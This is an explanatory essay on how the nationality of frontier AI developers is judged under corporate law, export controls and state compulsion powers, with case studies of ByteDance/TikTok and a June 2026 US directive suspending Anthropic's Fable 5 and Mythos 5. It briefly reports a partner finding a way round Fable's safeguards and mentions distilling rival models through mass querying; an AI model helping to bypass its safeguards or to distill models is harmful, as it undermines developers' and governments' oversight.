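# The Nationality of AI Companies with Global Investors, Staff and Markets

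## Frontier AI companies and the picture of two national teams

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Only about a dozen companies do this, and most people sort them by country without much thought, calling OpenAI American, DeepSeek Chinese and Mistral French. Governments do the same when they write export controls, award defence contracts or announce national AI strategies.

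Companies are hard to sort into national teams because a company can register in one country, keep its managers in a second, raise money in a third and sell to customers in all of them. Corporate nationality means attributing a company to a country, and people do this on different grounds. In *Corporate National Identity*, the company law scholars Milhaupt, Pargendler and Puchniak identify four (legal, economic, geopolitical and symbolic) and argue that the weight of each changes with the setting. Courts have their own, narrower tests.

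### The companies

Arguments about AI and national rivalry usually turn on these eleven developers.

| Developer | Headquarters | Parent | Known for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | None; on the Nasdaq exchange since November 2026 | Claude |
| Google DeepMind | London | Alphabet, in Mountain View, California | Gemini |
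| Meta | Menlo Park, California | None | Facebook, Llama |
| xAI | Palo Alto, California | SpaceX, in Starbase, Texas | Grok |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | None; grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer | DeepSeek models |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou | None | Online retail, Qwen |
| ByteDance | Beijing | None | TikTok, Doubao |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing | None | Kimi |
| Zhipu (Z.ai abroad) | Beijing | None; on the Hong Kong exchange since January 2026 | GLM |
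| Mistral | Paris | None | Mistral models |

Some of the entries under "parent" are much simplified. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a business in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls that business, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The foundation controls the Group without owning all of it. Microsoft held about 27% after a restructuring in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*, though funding rounds in 2026 will have changed that figure. OpenAI's shares do not yet trade on an exchange. Its president, Greg Brockman, expects the company to be ready for a listing in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*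 (Kitson, 2026).

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, no longer stands alone. It merged with SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, early in 2026, and SpaceX sold shares to the public that June. Anyone who buys SpaceX stock therefore now owns a sliver of a frontier AI developer, wherever they live.

Google DeepMind started as an independent London company, which Google bought in 2014. It is still headquartered in London but has a Californian parent. ByteDance has a more unusual structure. Its holding company is a Cayman Islands corporation and global institutional investors own most of its equity, as Milhaupt and colleagues point out, while its founder, a Chinese citizen, keeps voting control.

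### What a frontier developer needs, and where it can get it

An AI model of this type is a very long list of numbers called weights, which the company sets by training. During training, a computer predicts the next piece of a text, compares its prediction with the real text, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Training a frontier model occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the computer uses them to calculate an answer to each user's request. Each answer takes little computation, but the total grows with the number of users and the length of the tasks.

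A model's weights fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without the company's help. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Mistral have published the weights of major models. A bank in São Paulo can download one of these open-weight models, adapt it and run it on its own machines, and the developer cannot take it back. This already makes it harder to think of a model as having a nationality in the way a factory does.

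A developer needs compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which it trains and runs its models. It can build data centres itself or rent capacity from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which rents out computing by the hour or under long contracts. Anthropic rents on a large scale. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, so the commitments equal roughly thirteen years of sales at that rate. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* names Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, the British company Nscale and SpaceX, which owns a direct competitor, among its suppliers. Nearly all of them depend on TSMC, the Taiwanese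 manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The data centres can be in any country with the power, the permits and the right to import the chips.

AI companies seek so much capital because of sums like these, and capital crosses borders easily. Some of it comes from sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds owned by states. GIC (2026), which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, co-led Anthropic's funding round in May 2026, and Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, also took part. So did MGX, an investment company that the government of Abu Dhabi launched with the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners.

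Researchers come from abroad too. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in Beijing, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Mistral's three founders had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta. Few people have experience with large training runs, and when one of them changes employers, much of what they know goes with them.

Customers are the easiest of the four to find abroad, because a developer can sell access to its models online without opening a local office. Developers cannot always tell who is buying. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers probably include rival AI laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers.

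### Owning shares and having votes

A foreign state fund that puts billions into an AI company often gets very little say in the company's decisions. A share combines a right to part of the company's value with a right to vote on its decisions, and lawyers can separate the two.

Anthropic has separated them about as far as they will go. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock:

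- Class A shares, which the public buys, carry full economic rights and one vote each.
- Class N shares carry the same economic rights and almost no votes. Strategic business partners hold most of them.
- Class F consists of a single share with no economic rights at all and 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. A company belonging to the seven founders holds it.
- Class T has no economic rights either, but lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elect and remove a majority of the board.
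- Class E goes to employees other than the founders, and gives them a vote on a few limited matters.

Four founders who agree can decide any ordinary shareholder vote. An investor who bought every Class A share on the market would still be outvoted and could not choose most of the directors. Investors can also have influence without winning votes, since a company that expects to need another hundred billion dollars has reason to keep its backers happy. But the size of a foreign stake is not enough to show who makes the company's decisions.

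### The two-teams picture

In the two-teams picture, AI companies belong to an American or a Chinese side in a race between the two states. People in government and in the companies hold versions of it. The White House opened its July 2025 strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, by saying the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". When OpenAI explained why its nonprofit would stay in charge of the business, it wrote, "We want to make sure democratic AI wins over authoritarian AI." In its 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, China's State Council set the goal of making the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" (in the usual English translation) by 2030.

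These three statements frame the competition differently. The White House sentence is about one country prevailing. The Chinese plan sets a target for rank, though it also treats AI as a field of international competition. OpenAI's sentence is about kinds of government, which would put Mistral on the same side as OpenAI but would make it harder to place an investor from Abu Dhabi, a monarchy without competitive elections, on that side.

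Still, considerable evidence supports the picture of two national teams. Of the eleven developers in the table, five have an American headquarters or parent, five are in China and one is in France. The American and Chinese governments both treat the companies as national assets. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in mid-2026, describes the United States as gradually moving towards supervising its leading laboratories as strategic infrastructure while leaving them in private hands. It describes China as steering its companies through model registration, data rules, procurement and the allocation of compute, under official slogans such as "self-reliant and controllable".

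Viewing frontier AI companies as two national teams may also be turning them into national teams. An article in The Cairo Review argues that the more Washington cites the dangers of frontier AI to justify restrictions on China, the more reason Beijing has to conclude that American laboratories are part of a national-security project, and that both governments then pull their companies closer. This could be true even if the companies were not national teams to begin with.

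The two-teams picture amounts to three claims:

1. Each company belongs to one country.
2. That country's government can direct the company.
3. The gains from the company's work go to that country.

People usually assert these three claims together, but any one can be true without the others. A state might be able to stop a company from releasing a model while most of the profit goes to shareholders in other countries. A company might enrich the place where it employs people even though no official there can tell it what to do. For the race to be between nations, all three claims have to be true of the same country.

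Google DeepMind and ByteDance are difficult cases for the claim that each AI company belongs to one country. Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by the American company Alphabet, and ByteDance is based in Beijing but incorporated in the Cayman Islands. A defender of the claim can reply that some ties matter far more than others, since ByteDance's behavior can be explained without reference to where it is incorporated. The disagreement is then about which ties should count in deciding a company's nationality.

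Governments can block AI companies more easily than they can get good work out of unwilling ones. In 2026 the US government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to its model Fable 5 because of a reported way to bypass the safeguards. The Cairo Review says China has far more coercive leverage over private firms than the United States does, but warns that a laboratory under state command could lose its best researchers and fall behind. Governments therefore have only part of the control that the team metaphor implies.

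How widely the gains spread depends on the kind of gain. Economic gains reach shareholders, chip makers and users of cheap or free models around the world. Military and intelligence advantages may not spread at all. In June 2026 there were reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Foreign shareholders get no share of that advantage. People who think mainly about growth can therefore disagree with people who think mainly about war about which country a company belongs to, even if neither group has a fact wrong.

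Anthropic shows how the answers can differ for a single company. It is a Delaware corporation, and Mint noticed that the San Francisco address of its "principal executive offices" is a mail drop popular with start-ups. The American government uses its models and has restricted one of them. MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi state money, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Varghese (2026) reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX had made about $20 billion on its investment when the shares began trading in November 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that the fund has also backed OpenAI and xAI, Anthropic's American rivals.

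## How law decides a company's nationality

When a court has to decide a company's nationality, it doesn't usually weigh up all of the company's ties to different countries. It picks one and ignores the rest. Lawyers have three traditional tests for this:

- Under the incorporation test, a company has the nationality of the country under whose law its founders created it. Britain and the United States use this test to decide whose company law governs matters such as directors' duties and shareholders' rights.
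- Under the real seat test, a company has the nationality of the country where its central management sits. Many continental European countries have traditionally used this test to choose the governing company law. The European Court of Justice has limited the practice inside the EU, because it interfered with companies' freedom to set up in other member states.
- Under the control test, a company has the nationality of those who control it, usually through votes. Governments have mostly used it in wartime, and in industries such as airlines and media where they limit foreign ownership.

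Milhaupt and colleagues list taxation, diplomatic protection, coverage by investment treaties and constitutional rights among the things a company's nationality can affect. In 2018, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court turned away a complaint from the German office of Jones Day, an American law firm, about a search of the firm. Jones Day was formed under Ohio law and had its real seat in the United States, so it could not claim the constitutional protection open to domestic entities.

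Companies can get around all three tests. Registering somewhere else is mostly paperwork. Moving the headquarters costs more, but a number of Chinese-founded companies now have their management in Singapore. A controlling shareholder can also change citizenship. Chris Xu, who founded the fast-fashion company Shein in China and holds about 37% of it, became a citizen of Singapore. Under the control test, this changed Shein's nationality, although its ownership stayed the same.

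### Four cases

In Daimler v Continental Tyre (1916), an English-registered company that sold German tyres sued Daimler, a British car maker, for an unpaid debt during the First World War. Daimler replied that paying would be trading with the enemy, since the tyre company's directors and nearly all of its shareholders were Germans living in Germany. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, sided with Daimler, finding that the company's secretary had no authority to bring the lawsuit, but the case is famous for what the judges said about enemy character. They reasoned that a company is "incapable of loyalty, or enmity, or residence", so for the purposes of the wartime law they looked at the people who controlled it. Otherwise, German owners could have escaped the law by registering a company in England.

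In Re FG (Films) (1953), an English company asked to have *Monsoon*, a film shot in India, registered as British, which would have brought benefits under the film quotas. The company had £100 of capital, 90% of it American-owned, and no staff of its own. An American company had arranged and paid for the film. The judge refused because he thought the English company was only a front and had not really made the film. Milhaupt and colleagues count this as a use of the control test, which seems right, but ownership alone probably didn't decide the case. An American-owned studio in London with its own money and crew might well have succeeded.

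In Barcelona Traction (1970), the International Court of Justice held that Belgium could not bring a claim against Spain on behalf of shareholders in a company incorporated in Canada. The company supplied electricity in Spain and had mostly Belgian shareholders. It lost its business there after a Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948. The court reasoned that Spain's alleged wrong was against the company, so only Canada could bring a claim. The judges also worried that if every shareholder's government could sue, a state might face competing claims from many countries, and the claimants would change whenever shares changed hands.

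Hertz v Friend (2010) is the best-known modern statement of something like the real seat test, though it concerned American states rather than countries. Employees in California sued the car rental company Hertz over their pay. Hertz wanted to be in federal court, which was possible only if it and the employees were citizens of different states. By statute, a corporation is a citizen of both the state that incorporated it and the state where it has its principal place of business. The lower courts put that place in California, where Hertz did more business than in any other state. The US Supreme Court held instead that the principal place of business is the "nerve center" from which senior officers direct the company. This is normally the headquarters, which Hertz said was in New Jersey.

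The justices' main reason was simplicity. Finding one headquarters is easier than comparing staff, sales and property across fifty states, and it avoids long disputes over which court should hear a case. They added that a mail drop box would not count as a nerve center. A court would therefore have to find out where Anthropic's executives run the company, rather than rely on its San Francisco mail drop.

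The different purposes of the two rules explain fairly well why Daimler and Barcelona Traction were decided differently, though both companies were registered in one country and had owners in another. A ban on trading with the enemy is useless if enemy owners can collect the money through a local company. A rule about which government may sue has to identify a single government, and it has to be the same one after the shares are sold.

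Private firms set their own rules for deciding a company's nationality. S&P Dow Jones Indices admits only US companies to the S&P 500, the share index that many funds copy. It starts with the country of incorporation, the location of the operational headquarters and the main stock exchange listing. If it thinks a company chose its country of incorporation for convenience, it drops that factor. When the remaining two conflict, a committee considers other factors, including the company's assets, revenue, owners, currency and history, where its directors and employees are, and which nationality investors think it has. The index includes Accenture, which is incorporated in Ireland, and Garmin, which is incorporated in Switzerland.

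### Four facets and two newer tests

The S&P committee's approach is close to how Milhaupt and colleagues think about nationality in general. They divide it into four overlapping facets:

- The legal facet consists of the three traditional tests.
- The economic facet covers where a company has its assets, staff, suppliers and sales. The UN's trade and development body calculates an index from the foreign shares of a company's assets, sales and employment. Nestlé has at times scored above 90%, though few people would say it isn't Swiss.
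- The geopolitical facet is about whose interests people expect a company to serve when governments are in conflict. Foreigners own about 70% of the chip maker TSMC and hold six of its ten board seats, but it still needs the Taiwanese government's permission for joint ventures overseas.
- The symbolic facet is reputation. BYD, the Chinese car maker, sued a Brazilian news site over an article about its Chinese origins. It markets its local business as made by Brazilians for Brazilians.

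This describes well what people argue about. It is less useful for predicting who will win, because there is no formula for weighing the facets against each other, only the observation that geopolitics counts for more in tense periods.

Milhaupt and colleagues also see two new tests emerging. Under one, which they call a "data seat" doctrine, a company's nationality depends partly on where it keeps its data and who can access it. Under the older tests, a company could count as local because of its registration, managers and owners, even if engineers in another country can read its users' records. For an AI developer, those records would include people's conversations with its models.

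A data test can give different answers depending on whether a government emphasises where data is stored or who can legally access it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American provider to hand over data that it stores abroad. If a French hospital keeps its records on an American company's servers in Paris, the records are in France, but the United States may be able to obtain them legally.

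The government-influence test is about the leverage a state has over a company without owning much of it. Examples in China include Communist Party committees inside companies and tiny state shareholdings that come with a board seat. The United States now has examples too. U.S. Steel is Japanese under the control test, because Nippon Steel of Japan bought all of it in June 2025. But it looks American under a government-influence test, because the US government received a single "golden share" with no economic value and with vetoes over plant closures and other decisions. When the company announced that September that it would idle a plant in Illinois, the Commerce Secretary invoked the share and the company backed down.

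Both tests are easy to abuse because neither has a threshold. Every company is subject to some government's laws, so an official who wants to label a foreign company an arm of its home state can always find some state influence. Local businesses may then profit from the label. In April 2026 the Italian government limited the board seats of Sinochem, a Chinese state-owned company that holds 34% of the tyre maker Pirelli. The government had a real commercial reason, since new American rules on Chinese technology in cars threatened Pirelli's sales in North America, about a quarter of its revenue. But its interventions also shifted control to an Italian shareholder, Camfin, without Camfin having to buy Sinochem's stake.

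Other governments can copy the method. When the US government took a 10% stake in the chip maker Intel in 2025, Intel, which makes 76% of its revenue abroad, warned its shareholders that having the government as a large owner might bring new restrictions in other countries. American AI companies that sell to the US military could face such restrictions too.

### ByteDance and TikTok under each test

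ByteDance shows how much the answers can differ. Global institutional investors hold about 60% of its shares, employees hold 20%, and its co-founder Zhang Yiming holds 20%. His shares carry extra votes, which give him a voting majority. Until January 2026, the American arm of its video app TikTok was a California company whose executives worked in Singapore and Los Angeles.

| Test | ByteDance | TikTok in the US before January 2026 |
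| --- | --- | --- |
| Incorporation | Cayman Islands | United States |
| Real seat | China | Singapore or United States |
| Control | China, through Zhang's votes | China, through Zhang's votes in the parent |
| Data location | China for Douyin, the Chinese video app; other countries for TikTok | United States for storage; access disputed |
| Government influence | China | Disputed |

The control test makes ByteDance Chinese only if the nationality of Zhang, a private citizen, is treated as the company's. British judges reasoned this way in 1916, during wartime, but doing so in peacetime is a much bigger step, because Zhang is not the Chinese government. The state's own formal role is elsewhere in the group, where a state fund holds 1% of the subsidiary that runs Douyin, with a board seat and influence over content. ByteDance's main Chinese operating company also has a party committee, though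 Milhaupt and colleagues note that outsiders do not know exactly what such committees do.

Congress got around these difficulties in April 2024 by naming ByteDance and TikTok in a statute. For other companies, the Act combines the older tests. A company is "controlled by a foreign adversary" if it is incorporated or headquartered in a listed country such as China, if people or companies from there own at least 20% of it, or if it is subject to their direction or control. The Act required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the American market. The sale had to end any "operational relationship" between the two, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm.

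In January 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a free speech challenge to the Act, even though TikTok was incorporated separately from ByteDance and stored data in the United States. The justices accepted that Beijing could use its leverage over ByteDance to collect data on American users, citing Chinese laws that require companies to assist intelligence work. Their reasoning relied far more on government influence and access to data than on share ownership.

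The eventual deal also needed Beijing's consent, because Chinese export rules cover recommendation algorithms. It closed on 22 January 2026 and moved the American business into a joint venture with a majority-American board. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi took 15% each. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the Act's 20% threshold. It continues to license the algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on American users' data. ByteDance's American subsidiaries still handle advertising and e-commerce.

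Under the control test, TikTok's American business is now American, but whether it satisfies the Act is disputed. In March 2026 a shareholder in Alphabet and a shareholder in Meta, both competitors of TikTok, asked a federal appeals court to overturn President Trump's finding that the deal qualified. They objected to the algorithm licence, the shared commercial functions, and the seat on the venture's board for TikTok's global chief executive. Their case was still pending in May. The algorithm licence looks hard to reconcile with the Act's wording, which bans "any cooperation" over the algorithm, but courts tend to defer to presidents on national security.

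### How American technology rules draw the line

American export controls on advanced AI chips depend on where the customer has its headquarters, which a salesperson can check. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply these chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule therefore combines the real seat test with a check on the company's ultimate parent. ByteDance's Cayman registration doesn't exempt it, and a new subsidiary in Malaysia wouldn't be exempt either.

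On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, extended this headquarters test to remote access. Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to these companies. The test can also help a company. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand do not apply to qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or parent.

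Ownership still counts as evidence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of whether a data centre's customers are directly or indirectly Chinese-owned or controlled. A company could satisfy the headquarters wording on paper by moving its executives to Singapore, but a Chinese owner would probably still prompt questions.

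The Affiliates Rule instead uses a numerical ownership test. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exporters cannot send controlled goods without a licence, and added the Chinese AI developer Zhipu to it in January 2025. According to BIS (2025), the rule automatically applies the same restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations own at least 50%, directly or indirectly.

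The 50% rule adds together stakes held by different listed organisations, so 30% and 20% are enough. Restrictions also pass down a chain. If a listed company owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the rule covers B, even though the listed company's economic interest in B is only a quarter. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* points out that the test is about ownership, not control. If someone with 20% of a company's shares and most of its votes, as Zhang has at ByteDance, were listed, the rule would not automatically cover the company. This is odd for a security rule, since a passive owner with 50% would trigger it, but ownership is easy to check.

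The Affiliates Rule is not in force as of December 2026. It applied for about six weeks from the end of September 2025, until BIS suspended it for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, when the rule will return unless BIS acts again. Until then, according to the law firm Blank Rome, the older "legally distinct" standard applies. Under that standard, the restrictions generally reach only the organisations on the list, though exporters should still check for signs that an unlisted subsidiary will pass goods to its listed parent.

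Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the timing to the trade truce between the United States and China, in which Washington suspended the rule and Beijing, in return, suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. For now, whether American law treats a half-owned subsidiary as part of its listed Chinese parent therefore depends on that truce.

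Thresholds vary in other laws too. The TikTok statute sets a 20% threshold. A 2025 rule on Chinese technology in connected cars sets no percentage and covers suppliers under Chinese ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction. The government's review of foreign investments can cover minority stakes well short of control.

### Why the answers don't have to agree

A company can hold several nationalities because each rule solves a different problem and no higher authority reconciles the results. Directors and shareholders need to know in advance which country's company law applies, so the place of incorporation works well as a test. A wartime government cares about who gets the money, and an export official wants to know who will end up using exported chips. A single test would be simpler, but it would serve some of these purposes badly.

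In June 2026, commenting on the paper by Milhaupt and colleagues, the law scholar Roy Shapira argued that a company's identity is increasingly separate from the influence over it, and that both companies and states gain from the gap. A company can present itself differently to customers, investors and regulators while someone else controls it in private.

Legal nationality therefore doesn't help either side much in arguing about the two-teams picture. ByteDance's Cayman registration is weak evidence that it isn't Chinese, because Chinese technology companies commonly use Cayman companies to attract foreign capital. Anthropic's Delaware registration is also weak evidence that it would serve American interests in a crisis. In both cases, it matters more which government could give the company an order it would have to obey.

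## Which government can compel the company

Under the compulsion test, a company belongs to the country whose government can force it to act or stop it from acting. The government must be able to give an order the company would rather refuse, and to punish refusal heavily enough that the company obeys. Willing cooperation doesn't count, so if OpenAI sells a model to the US Army because it wants the business, the sale is not evidence that the US government can compel it.

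Read loosely, the test gives every large company dozens of nationalities, because nearly any government can compel a company to do something. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month while it made changes. This did not make OpenAI an Italian company, because Italy's power was over a service on its territory, and OpenAI could have avoided the order by leaving the Italian market.

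A government has more power over a company that it can treat as its own. It can give orders about what the company does in other countries, and the company can't escape those orders without abandoning most of its staff, offices and assets. The test is therefore most useful for establishing which government can command the company's behaviour worldwide, and how much the company would have to give up to escape that government's control.

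A government may be able to stop a company without being able to direct it. It can forbid a sale, a release or a merger, and officials can usually see whether the company has complied. Directing a company means making it build, change or hand over something. An order to hand over a file is fairly easy to enforce, but when unwilling researchers train a model, officials may not be able to tell whether poor results come from a lack of effort or a difficult problem. A government that can only stop a company can therefore keep the company's work away from rivals without being sure of getting it for itself.

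### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the US government used its power to stop a frontier developer, Anthropic, which had recently released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against uses such as finding security holes in software. Mythos 5 went to a smaller group of customers with some of those safeguards removed.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to any foreign person. In US export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details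 of the security concern.

Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. A company can estimate a user's location from an internet connection, but that doesn't distinguish a Canadian engineer in Seattle from an American one. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what went wrong. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already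 knew about and other public models could find.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The approved organisations were American and run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

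On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and deal with security risks. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

The government's power to stop Anthropic gave it some power to direct the company. On paper the letter only restricted exports, but Anthropic made commitments to get its models back. The published commitments are about security and do not oblige the company to build anything for the state.

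The episode is weaker evidence about nationality than it appears, because American export rules apply to items in the United States, or of American origin, whoever owns them. A French company that trained and ran its model in Virginia could have received the same letter. But that company could have moved future work to France, while Anthropic's executives and main offices are in the United States, where a wilful breach of export law can bring up to twenty years in prison.

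### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. Officials had used these letters mainly for chips and chipmaking equipment, and HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Nvidia received some in 2025 about its sales to China. The letters usually concern particular buyers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the breadth of the Anthropic order as unprecedented.

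According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter rested on two legal grounds:

- Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22 of the export regulations, which allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

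The military intelligence ground doesn't easily justify an order covering every foreigner in the world. A risk that Chinese spies will use Fable might be a reason to block Chinese users or check identities, but it isn't an obvious one for cutting off Canadians. Commerce could answer that people lie about who they are and resell their access. Anthropic earns revenue from customers who break its terms, which gives that answer some support.

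A more basic objection is that using software over the internet had not counted as an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover it.

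For foreign persons inside the United States, the argument depends on the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to them as exporting it to their home country. But a release has to reveal the technology, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and a Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

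Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival could distill a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Enough access could then reveal much of what makes the original valuable, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. The Harvard essay argues that sharing object code isn't a controlled release just because someone could laboriously reverse engineer it, so providing access to a model shouldn't become one because someone could laboriously distill it. The comparison is imperfect because distilling a frontier model may be much more rewarding than reverse engineering a program, but that seems a better reason to change the rules than to reinterpret the current ones.

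Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. This theory would support controls on particular kinds of answer more easily than a ban on all use by foreigners.

No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. In Legion LegalTech v United States, it asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing that the order went beyond what the export-control statutes allow, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic had restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on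 AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's lawyers, Spencer Fane.

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips avoids this problem because it requires a licence to ship the chips, and shipping a chip abroad is plainly an export.

### Other American powers

The CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that a provider stores abroad. It grew out of a case in which Microsoft refused to hand over a customer's emails because it stored them in Ireland, and Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering the case. The Act covers any data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", though investigators still need a warrant for the contents of messages. In the Justice Department's view, it can also apply to foreign providers with enough business in the United States.

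In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France. Senators asked whether he could guarantee, under oath, that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the agreement of the French authorities. He said he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened and that Microsoft challenges requests it considers unfounded.

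His answer follows from the Act, because Microsoft's parent company in Washington state has to obey American courts even if French staff look after the data. The Act covers only disclosure, so officials couldn't use it to make a company alter a model or cut off a French customer.

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, comes closer to giving the government a power to direct companies. The president can make a company accept government orders that he considers necessary for national defence and fill them before its other orders. In March 2020 President Trump invoked it to make General Motors give priority to ventilators. In October 2023 President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers to require AI developers to report on very large training runs. Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it.

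It is unclear whether the US government could use the Defense Production Act to get a model the developer doesn't want to supply. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may reject a priority order for a product it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that a model without its usual safeguards is a different product, and that its usage policy is one of its terms of sale. The government could argue that removing a restriction is a small change to something the company already sells. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of the company's models, but did not go through with it.

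Companies sometimes comply before a government orders them to. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before release. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another American developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the review process can be, given what had just happened to Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company agreed to such a request because it thought the request was sensible or because it feared receiving a letter like Lutnick's, and the result of the compulsion test depends on which it was.

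### China's powers

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. American politicians often cite it as proof that any Chinese company will spy for the state if asked.

Article 8 of China's National Intelligence Law requires intelligence work to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations, and the law doesn't spell out what a company must hand over or whether it applies to foreign subsidiaries. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, published a legal opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun arguing that the law did not oblige it to plant listening equipment in its products.

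The American law scholar Donald Clarke replied in 2019 that the opinion had answered the wrong question. He argued that a company deciding whether to refuse a security agency's request cares about what will happen if it refuses, and that China has no independent courts in which the company could expect to beat the agency. His argument seems right to the extent that the agency really wants something. It also means Article 7 makes less difference than people assume, because the pressure would exist without it.

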